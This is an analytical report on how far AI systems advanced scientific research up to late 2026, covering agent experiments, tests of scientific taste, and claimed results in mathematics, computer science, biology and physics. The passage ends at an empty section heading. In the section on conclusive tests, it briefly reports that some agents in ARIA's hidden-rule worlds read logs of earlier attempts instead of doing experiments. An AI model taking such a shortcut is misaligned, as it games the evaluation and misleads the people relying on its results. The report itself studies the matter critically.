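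They also retell a story by the mathematician William Thurston. As a graduate student, he proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other mathematicians left the field, although plenty of interesting questions remained. He had solved the problems faster than other people could understand the solutions. If AI does this across mathematics, whole areas might lose the people who would have asked the next questions.

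The argument has strengths, but its causal claim is less certain than it sounds. If ideas get harder to find, society needs more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress, and more researchers write more papers. The number of papers would then rise while progress stayed flat, but the papers would not be slowing progress, and publishing less would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the decline in progress relative to inputs is much clearer than the trend in total progress.

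AI may also help with the problem Chu and Evans describe, that there are too many papers for people to read, because an AI system can read all of them. The results from Bing and from citations are weak evidence that AI already sends some people to less famous work. But this helps only if different systems don't all miss the same papers. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study of leading models from four companies whose errors in chemistry and physics had correlations above 0.8, so a paper that one model misses, the others may miss too. AI's ability to read everything could also help catch errors. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects that already use AI to look for mistakes in published papers, and they think such tools deserve far more effort than another program for writing literature reviews.

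A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raises a more basic objection, that the essay describes AI much like the language models of July 2025, whereas the forecasts it criticises are about future systems that may be very different. A system that proposes and tests theories would not fit the comparison with ancient astronomy. The argument about institutions still holds, since journals, funders and hiring committees would have to deal with whatever those systems produce. But the objection limits how far anyone can project the publication record forward. The disruption index needs five years of citations, so nobody can calculate it for a paper that appears in October 2026 until October 2031.

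## Experiments on how well AI does research

Researchers can give a current AI system a task and judge the result within weeks, so experiments can provide answers sooner than citation counts. Experiments can also separate three abilities that publication statistics mix together: carrying out a study, choosing a question worth asking, and replacing a framework (the concepts and laws a field takes for granted). A physicist who repeats an old measurement of the gravitational constant is carrying out a study. One who asks why a dozen such measurements disagree has chosen a question, and if the answer were that the law of gravity is wrong, physics would need a new framework. Most tests of AI measure how well it carries out studies, but foundational advances depend at least as much on the other two abilities.

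### Carrying out a given study

AI does best when a computer can score the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several contests of this kind in which agents outperformed human experts, including one to speed up the training of a small language model. AI also does well on hard problems with a definite answer. According to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems. When its answers differed from the experts', the experts sometimes found mistakes in their own solutions.

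Much research has no such score, so Kirgis and colleagues designed a more open-ended test. They took questions from two unpublished machine learning papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. One was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

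The agents handled nearly all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. But they then tested their ideas on small datasets, many of them artificial or hand-picked, and gave up on the ideas too soon. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could exist, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their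 model budget unspent.

So the agents could do the work, but partway through a project they lacked the judgement to tell when an idea had been fairly tested and when to start again. This result doesn't conflict with OpenAI's announcement of an "automated research intern", because the company defines the intern as a system that does well-defined tasks.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not just report failure, which may have encouraged the negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But when they reran the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, the model failed in similar ways, though it did find real-world data. Blind peer review would remove some of the bias, but it is erratic.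 After NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the organisers found that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted ones.

The best evidence on laboratory work is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, in which 153 novices did laboratory tasks with or without AI models from mid-2025. The trial found no significant difference on the main outcome. This doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and trained scientists might gain more or less than novices. If machines control the whole experiment, AI doesn't need a person to do the manual work. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a set-up at Yale University where Claude chooses laser pulses, fires them at a rubidium atom and collects the data. It can do in one night what would take a person a week.

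Doing the steps of a job faster does not always produce more finished work. Separate field studies of programmers, one by He and colleagues and one by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that code output rose far more than software releases. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer and colleagues found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. One would expect this if a bottleneck, such as testing or deciding what to build, limits releases.

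Checking can also slow research down. In another case that Sky News Arabia describes, ChatGPT and Claude chose a topic in high-energy physics and drafted a paper within hours, but people then needed weeks to check it.

### Choosing a question worth asking

The physicist Suvrat Raju told Sky News Arabia that current models lack scientific taste, the ability to pick questions worth researching. Taste is hard to measure, but several studies have tried to compare AI's ideas with those of human researchers.

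*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 economics papers that language models wrote on their own for a University of Zurich project with 41 human papers from two leading journals. To judge the ideas separately, Li had a language model condense each paper into a paragraph that left out the results and didn't reflect how well the paper was written. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions, then estimated the probability that each idea was exceptional. The average was 47.1 percent for the human papers and 16.5 percent for the AI papers. The gap in execution was smaller, with average scores out of 5 of 4.38 for the human papers and 3.84 for the AI papers. AI did about as well as people at checking whether results held up under different assumptions.

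Only 7 of the 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. If the two scores are as unrelated among human papers as they are in the whole sample, about a quarter of the human papers would do the same.

Li attributes 71 percent of the quality gap to ideas by dividing the gap in ideas (2.23 standard deviations) by the sum of the gaps in ideas and execution (2.23 + 0.90). This calculation doesn't establish how much each contributes to a paper's overall quality. In a tournament where a language model compared whole papers, a paper's rank correlated more strongly with its execution score (0.40) than with its idea score (0.22).

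No human expert graded anything in this study. The models that judged the ideas were trained mainly on management research, with journal prestige as the measure of quality, so they would favour the kind of work that prestigious journals publish. The project's design may also have made the ideas worse. Its software looks for policy changes to study, and 74 percent of the AI papers used the same method, compared with 24 percent of the human papers. This method compares how outcomes changed in places with and without a new policy.

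Individual research ideas from AI can look very good before anyone tests them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study in which an AI agent and experts in language processing both wrote research ideas. Reviewers who did not know the source rated the agent's ideas as more novel. When researchers in a later study carried out ideas from both sources, the ones that had seemed highly novel did not hold up. The survey also warns that rating ideas one at a time can't detect repetition. A thousand ideas might each differ from the published literature and still follow a handful of templates.

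Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, looked for this kind of repetition in 219,655 ideas from 12 fields. They combined five ways of organising an AI agent with five language models and gave each combination sets of five related papers to start from. Most of the agents could also search for more papers. The table compares the agents' ideas with human papers, which are the starting papers in the first row and later papers that cited at least one of them in the other rows.

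| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

Only 10.5 percent of the AI ideas posed a research question not in the starting papers, while 90.4 percent introduced a new method. So the agents mostly proposed new ways to answer existing questions. This resembles the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found among published papers that use AI, although here no human authors steered the work.

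The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI. The agents had to build on the starting set of papers, but human papers can cite that set in passing while dealing with something quite different, so they will be spread widely. It is also hard to judge whether 10.5 percent is low without the same figure for human papers, since most normal science also keeps its existing questions. Tang and Yang had to estimate the citation score of each AI idea from similar human papers, a method that predicts the citations of real papers only weakly. The keyword measure gives higher scores to popular topics, so Maxwell's theory would have scored badly in 1866, when most physicists were working on something else.

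### Better prompts and newer models

All the agents in Tang and Yang's study already had instructions to be original. The prompt for one of them, Agent Laboratory, includes a request for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were almost as far from the starting papers as human work was, with a distance of 0.382, but they were more alike than the average agent's ideas and covered fewer of the next year's keywords. The agents differ in more than their prompts, so the prompt's wording may not be the cause, but asking for novelty evidently wasn't enough to produce variety. Ideas from different language models were further apart than AI ideas on average, which closed about a third of the gap to human papers.

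OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best-known commercial model in the study, matched the human papers on the citation score but did worse than all four of the smaller open models on variety and on distance from the starting papers. One possible reason is that training a model to give reliably good answers also makes its answers more alike. The result is evidence against assuming that a more capable model will explore more widely.

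In trial runs with less reasoning, Kirgis and colleagues' agents only skimmed the literature and wrote worse papers, but more reasoning did not change their main failures. After those trial runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' software, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the underlying problems. This small test of the feedback loop, in which one AI system tries to make another a better researcher, produced little improvement.

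### Replacing a framework

Djajadikerta argues that current AI is badly suited to finding new frameworks because of how developers train it. Most systems learn by reducing their prediction errors on a dataset whose quantities people have already chosen. Training rewards a system for predicting those quantities better, but not for finding that other quantities matter more or for explaining the same data with fewer principles. AI agents that judge their own ideas usually look for agreement with established results and approval from simulated reviewers, and a new framework would score badly on both.

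Djajadikerta gives the example of William Farr, who studied London's cholera outbreak of 1849. Farr found that deaths fell with height above the Thames and concluded that bad air was collecting in low places. The low districts were actually closer to contaminated water. An AI system trained on his records could have predicted which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest, but his records contained no data on microbes. Djajadikerta sees a similar limit in GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million new materials in 2023. Most of them were known crystal structures with one element swapped for another.

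The cholera case also suggests a way around the problem, which is to let an AI agent request new data so that it is not confined to the variables somebody else chose. John Snow, a London doctor, concluded that cholera spread through water decades before Robert Koch identified the microbe. Some of his best evidence came from adding a new variable, the company that supplied each house with water, to official death records.

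Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a similar argument in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He distinguishes abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising, from deduction, which draws conclusions from rules, and induction, which finds patterns in data. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy thinks language models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient, but can't invent a kind of explanation that nobody has put into words. He concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions. But nothing would have led it to those assumptions, because Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly and a hidden planet seemed to explain the rest.

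Einstein did have another signal, however, which was a conflict between two theories. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, while in special relativity nothing travels faster than light. An AI system could notice such a conflict without any new measurements. The way developers train a system also doesn't settle what it can do, just as evolution produced Einstein without rewarding his ancestors for theories of gravity. Djajadikerta and Zahavy give good reasons why current training doesn't aim at new frameworks, but experiments are needed to show whether the ability can arise anyway.

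*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small experiment that gave a language model with 20 billion parameters pairs of candidate explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the existing framework. Three pairs came from history, such as Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's version, and two were invented. The model was right 87 percent of the time with the real names and 48 percent of the time, about chance, when neutral labels replaced them. Its accuracy held up only on the relativity pair, because relativity's formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. On the other four pairs, the model got 17 of 48 relabelled trials right.

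This suggests that the model mostly recognised famous episodes rather than understanding what makes something a reinterpretation. Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model also scored 83 percent on the invented pairs when they had names. The words probably carried useful information, as they would for a scientist. The test used only five pairs, repeated twelve times each, and a small model from 2025.

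### Models trained only on old texts

We can't test whether a model could have discovered relativity if its training data already describes the theory. Demis Hassabis has therefore suggested training a model only on texts written up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a recent attempt at such a test, called Machina Mirabilis, but still treats the question as open.

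Levine, Duvenaud and Radford built one of the largest models of this kind, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English texts published before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They propose testing whether it can come up with later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but they don't report a result. Their closest experiment is in programming. After seeing a few examples of Python, a language created some sixty years after its cutoff, the model wrote some correct programs, all of them single lines or slight changes to the examples. In one case it did go slightly beyond its training data. Given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

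Later knowledge is hard to keep out of a model's training data. Despite filtering, talkie contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, since a model that can describe events after its cutoff was probably trained on later text. Even a few modern footnotes about relativity could spoil a discovery test.

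A larger problem is that little old text exists, and much of it is in poor condition. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30 percent as efficiently from the output of conventional scanning software as from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70 percent. They estimate that they could collect enough text for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. If such a model failed to discover relativity, we could conclude little about the systems of 2026, which are far more capable but cannot be tested this way because their training data covers Einstein's work.

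Ending the training texts in 1911 also makes the test easier than it looks. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the sun bends starlight. A model trained on those papers would already have the starting assumption that Zahavy considers the hard part. Testing whether a model could come up with that assumption would require training texts that end before 1907.

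No test with a historical cutoff has yet given a conclusive result in either direction.

### What a conclusive test would need

Results like these can go out of date within months, and sometimes the test itself is wrong. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere rechecked 250 answers marked as errors on physics benchmarks and found only 12 real mistakes in physics, according to The News International. A leading model had scored about 32 percent on one benchmark. It scored 94.4 percent on the 54 problems that remained after the check, but it had four attempts at each, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

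Researchers have repeated few of the experiments with newer models. Kirgis and colleagues reran one of their two questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and plan a larger study that will include Opus 5 and Fable 5. Tang and Yang's GPT-5.4 results cover only one 2026 model. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial has not, as far as is known, been repeated with 2026 models. Several recent systems have failed at choosing questions and judging results, but nobody knows how many of these failures the latest models share.

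*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks rediscovering a known law as the weakest kind of evidence, because the answer may have been in the training data. A test with a cutoff date is better. The best is an unsolved problem, where the available information and the human contributions are recorded before anyone knows the result. AI has already solved some open problems in mathematics. But a solved problem is evidence of a new framework only if solving it required one, and it may take decades to tell, as with Maxwell's theory.

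Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing whether a model generates the right questions about a discovery made after its training ended. Researchers could then use the strongest current models instead of weak ones trained on old books. Finding enough suitable discoveries is difficult, since few recent results are recognisably foundational.

Tests set in invented worlds avoid both leaked answers and the wait for new results. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), an agent places test particles in a simulated world with unfamiliar laws, watches how they move and tries to work out why. The benchmark checks both its predictions and its explanation of them. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) likewise scores separate stages of a model's reasoning, not only its final answer. Agents can still find shortcuts. When ARIA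 (2026), a British research funding agency, tested agents in worlds with hidden rules, some looked through the logs of earlier attempts instead of doing experiments.

People can take such a test too, which is an advantage over tests based on the history of physics. Almost every physicist alive in 1907 failed to discover general relativity, so an AI system's failure to discover it would not show that the system is worse than a typical physicist. If physicists and AI systems explored the same hundred invented worlds, researchers could compare how often each group found the underlying law.

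Some of those worlds should have no new law to find. Le Verrier was right to propose a hidden planet in the case of Neptune but wrong in the case of Mercury. If a test included only cases like Mercury, a system that always rejected the existing theory would get a perfect score.

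## Scientific results obtained with AI

Solving an open problem is strong evidence of research ability if nobody has already solved it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found published solutions Bloom had missed, which made it a useful literature search but not new mathematics.

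Within a year, AI systems were solving problems that really were open. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem. Much larger claims followed in the next six months.

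### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Engineers routinely find approximate solutions, but mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one. They had been working on a rival proof in September, and critics accused OpenAI of bullying them.

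The institute has so far declared only one Millennium problem solved, the Poincaré conjecture. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so it could not recognise either Navier–Stokes solution before late 2028. If the solutions are correct, they settle a question about equations that physicists have used since the nineteenth century, without changing the equations.

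On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results. In *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, The Next Web (2026) counts 722 manuscripts, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs and confirming that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them.

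Even when a paper has a Lean proof, somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper's title. OpenAI itself says that the manuscripts without a Lean proof could contain errors. Mathematicians will need a long time to read several hundred papers, so the value of most of them is unknown.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest single case is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

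ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers and ask where it equals zero. Apart from some well-understood cases, the hypothesis places every zero on a single line, where the real part of *s* is ½. The zeros control how far the number of primes strays from a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is wrong by no more than about 1.1 million. (The actual error is about 38,000.)

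In August 2026 Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Anthropic reported that the attempt had produced a new result about the zeta function. Scientific American wrote at the time that the problem was no closer to a solution. On 20 November Alpöge posted a proof he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions.

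*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length from a four-page note in which Alpöge describes the division of labour. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and found where to apply them to the full problem. Claude then went far ahead of him. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem. That argument depends on making an expression vanish many times over at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude used a chain of constructions called theta lifts instead. A longer chain strengthens the result but also increases the error. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which gives the square-root accuracy that the hypothesis requires.

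The proof appeared as 17 million lines of Lean code with no conventional paper. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
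- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

An error would therefore go undetected only if all these programs failed in the same way. It is hard to think of a long human proof that was checked so thoroughly so soon.

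Mathematicians do not yet understand why the theorem is true. "We don't even know," said the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes. An expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's explanatory note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called the note messy, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*. Alpöge accepts part of this criticism. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he released a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and that his work with AI had produced over 250,000 pages. Mathematicians may come to understand the argument fairly quickly, because on 25 November Anthropic researchers released a version of 76,000 lines, less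 than a two-hundredth of the original length, and a mathematician at the University of Waterloo has since written two guides to it.

It is also unclear how much time AI saved. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof of more than 900 pages that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. His former adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called it credible and without major gaps, in a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Masullo said it was not fit to submit. People would have proved the hypothesis within a few years anyway if his approach works, but AI could have saved decades if it fails, as most attempts on this problem have.

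### Hard problems in computer science

On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that its AI had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, a list of conditions on *n* yes-or-no variables in which each condition involves three of them. The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables satisfies the whole list. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. Cleverer methods had brought this down to roughly 2^(0.39n), and the hypothesis states that improvement has to stop somewhere:

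every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ > 0

To refute it, an algorithm has to get below this limit for every δ, however small. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's algorithm does so and can also count the solutions. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the paper does, but this is still enough to refute the hypothesis. The paper's exact figure therefore depends on an argument that no computer has checked.

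OpenAI had three scientists spend ten days making its proof readable before publication, and academics criticised the company for choosing the experts itself (GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*). Nobody had yet read all of the material from either company. Impagliazzo, Paturi and MIT's Ryan Williams, who has long doubted the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. In early December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described both results as claims.

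Nobody will use these algorithms soon. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only for puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables. For comparison, the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms.

The theoretical effect would be much larger. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers assume the hypothesis. Many of them prove that if it is true, no algorithm can solve a particular problem faster than a certain limit. If the hypothesis is false, those theorems would remain correct but would no longer rule out faster algorithms. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that around 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look (NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*). Researchers could then look for fast algorithms where they had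 thought the search pointless. Disproving an assumption that a field relies on is closer to a foundational advance than proving something nearly everyone already believed.

Both companies say their systems found the proof on the same day, 16 October. In November they again published proofs of the same conjecture on the same day. This fits the pattern of multiple discovery that Merton described, and it suggests that the two companies' efforts overlap a good deal. They may also time their announcements to match, which would make the coincidence look greater than it is.

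The November conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, dates from 1979. The determinant and the permanent of a table of numbers are the same sum of products, except that half the terms in the determinant have a minus sign. Those signs let a computer calculate the determinant of a 20-by-20 table with only a few thousand multiplications, whereas the best general methods for the permanent need millions, and the gap widens quickly with size. The conjecture implies that no efficient method for the permanent exists. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independent checkers accepted Anthropic's Lean proof, but found no public record of a full review by human experts.

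A day later, OpenAI claimed to have settled how fast computers can multiply matrices. Doubling the size of two square matrices multiplies the work by eight with the school method and by about 5.2 with the best method previously known. OpenAI claims that the lowest possible exponent for this growth is exactly 2.25, which would multiply the work by about 4.8. Many researchers had expected an exponent of 2, which would multiply it by four.

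This result matters for the feedback loop because AI training consists largely of multiplying matrices. If the method were faster in practice, the next AI system would be cheaper to train. But methods with record-low exponents have usually been faster only for matrices far larger than anyone uses, and nobody has yet shown that this one runs faster on a real chip.

### AlphaFold's longer record

AlphaFold is the best case for judging effects on later research, because biologists have used it for more than five years. By 2020 they had determined the shapes of about 170,000 proteins by experiment, and a single protein could take months or years. DeepMind's researchers designed a neural network and trained it on those structures. They then entered a contest to predict protein shapes from sequences supplied by the organisers. Only the laboratories that had just measured the shapes knew them. AlphaFold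 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is considered comparable to experiment. In 2022 DeepMind and its partners published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

Predictions of protein structure have changed laboratory practice. X-ray crystallographers often need a rough model of a protein before they can interpret their measurements, and a prediction now usually provides one. In 2024 biologists used AlphaFold to find a protein on zebrafish sperm, Tmem81, that helps the sperm bind to the egg. AlphaFold predicted which proteins would fit together, and the biologists confirmed the prediction in fish.

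An Innovation Growth Lab analysis, cited in Google DeepMind's five-year review, found that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40 percent more new experimental structures than comparable researchers. Those structures also tend to be less like known ones, which goes against the worry that AI confines scientists to what is already well studied. The most productive laboratories may simply have adopted the tool first, a limitation shared by other studies of AI users. Even so, the finding suggests that AlphaFold has not replaced experiments and may have led to more of them.

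Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that even some very confident ones were wrong in places. They recommend treating a prediction as a hypothesis. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the protein folds into it, so it answered the question Anfinsen posed in 1972 but did not change our understanding of the underlying chemistry. One could still call it foundational because it changed biology's methods. I think it has the best claim to being foundational of any AI result so far, but it depended on half a century of experimental data, and few other fields have comparable data.

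### AI agents in biology

Newer systems generate hypotheses as well as predictions. *Nature* published papers on two of them in 2026, and Dnews describes how the work was shared.

FutureHouse, a non-profit in San Francisco, used its system Robin to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed a strategy, chose candidate drugs and designed experiments. People ran the experiments and gave the results to Robin, which analysed them and planned the next round. Its leading candidate was ripasudil, an eye drug that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

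The team estimates that the process was about 200 times faster than conventional research. That figure makes sense only for the reading and analysis, as the laboratory work went no faster than usual. FutureHouse said in 2025 that the work took about two and a half months from conception to submission. If all of it had been 200 times faster, conventional research would have taken more than 40 years. Nobody yet knows whether the drug helps patients with this disease.

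Google's Co-Scientist looked for approved drugs that might treat forms of leukaemia and suggested targets for treating liver fibrosis. Scientists supplied information throughout and helped rank the ideas. In a separate test, researchers asked it why many species of bacteria share a particular set of genes linked to antibiotic resistance. Within days it arrived at the same hypothesis as a group that had studied the question for nearly ten years but had not yet published its answer.

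That comparison somewhat overstates the system's achievement, because the ten years included the experiments that showed the hypothesis was right, while Co-Scientist only had to propose it. *New Scientist* also reported in 2025 that the group had published a key part of the answer two years earlier, and that Co-Scientist had access to that paper. Combining published findings is still a contribution, since other scientists could have read the same paper and apparently did not draw the conclusion.

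Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system raises a similar question. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, 2026) reported that a group in Copenhagen had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the model started from unpublished human work. Judging how much it added would require a record of what the scientists gave it and when.

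### Two results in physics

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had long assumed that a certain kind of gluon interaction has a probability of exactly zero in the simplest approximation. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), Alfredo Guevara, Alex Lupsasca and colleagues show that the usual argument fails when the particles' directions line up in a special way. The physicists posed the problem and worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand, which gave unwieldy expressions. GPT-5.2 simplified these expressions and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model then spent about twelve hours finding a proof, which the physicists checked with standard methods.

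Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the paper journal-level research that advances theoretical physics. His comment appeared in OpenAI's announcement, and two of the authors work for OpenAI. The result corrects an assumption within the existing theory, and nobody has presented it as a new law. No experiment can test the result directly, because the special alignment does not occur for real particles in ordinary space and time.

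The second result is a set of designs for gravitational-wave detectors. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari (2025) had an AI search program vary the arrangement of lasers and mirrors in a simulated detector. It found 50 designs that outperformed, in simulation, the best human plans for the next generation of detectors. The physicist Aephraim Steinberg pointed out that anything new from the program is something thousands of people had missed in 40 years of thinking about these detectors. But nobody has built any of the designs, and engineers would have to build one before astronomers could learn anything from it.

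### Credit for the work

The companies disagree about authorship of such results. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI has signed its mathematics papers with only the company's name since May, Anthropic lists Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which reserves credit and responsibility for people.

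David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, says that authorship used to combine having the idea, writing the text, answering questions and taking the blame for mistakes. An AI model can take on some of these roles but not all. The human contribution also varies a lot between cases. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers thinks that no person deserves credit for the solution to the unit distance problem, even though the model used difficult mathematics that people had developed. In the Riemann case, Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

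The disputes could slow research as well as affect reputations. Conrad says Masullo avoided AI partly because he feared a model might use his ideas without crediting him. If others react the same way, mathematicians will share less unfinished work, and people and AI systems will have less to build on.

### Why mathematics is ahead

The fields differ in what it takes to find out whether a result is right.

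| Result | What would settle it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | A proof checker | Passed within a day |
| Refutation of the exponential time hypothesis | A proof checker and expert readers | Lean proofs exist; review under way |
| AlphaFold's predictions | Measuring the protein | Accurate in blind tests; each new use still needs checking |
| Robin's eye drug | A trial in patients | Laboratory tests only |
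| New gravitational-wave detectors | Building one | Simulations only |

In mathematics, AI has sped up the whole cycle, including checking proofs. Even the slow work of translating a proof into Lean has become much faster. People had expected this to take years for Fermat's Last Theorem, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude finished in 11 days, proving about 30,300 smaller theorems along the way. In biology and experimental physics, AI has mostly shortened the work that comes before testing.

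Fast checking also helps AI improve, because a model can learn from millions of attempts that a computer marks right or wrong. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at AI research. Understanding AI is more cautious, arguing that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The evidence from biology and physics is not yet enough to show which view is right. For example, a drug proposed in 2026 would still be in trials, however capable the AI that chose it.

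Mathematics already has a small feedback loop, in which one AI's output seems to have helped another AI and its human partner. Alpöge's timeline of his proof begins with a result that OpenAI released on 6 October, and he and Claude finished the proof about six weeks later. The loop makes mathematics faster, but it improves AI itself only if some of the results, such as faster matrix multiplication, work in practice.

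### Failures that nobody announces

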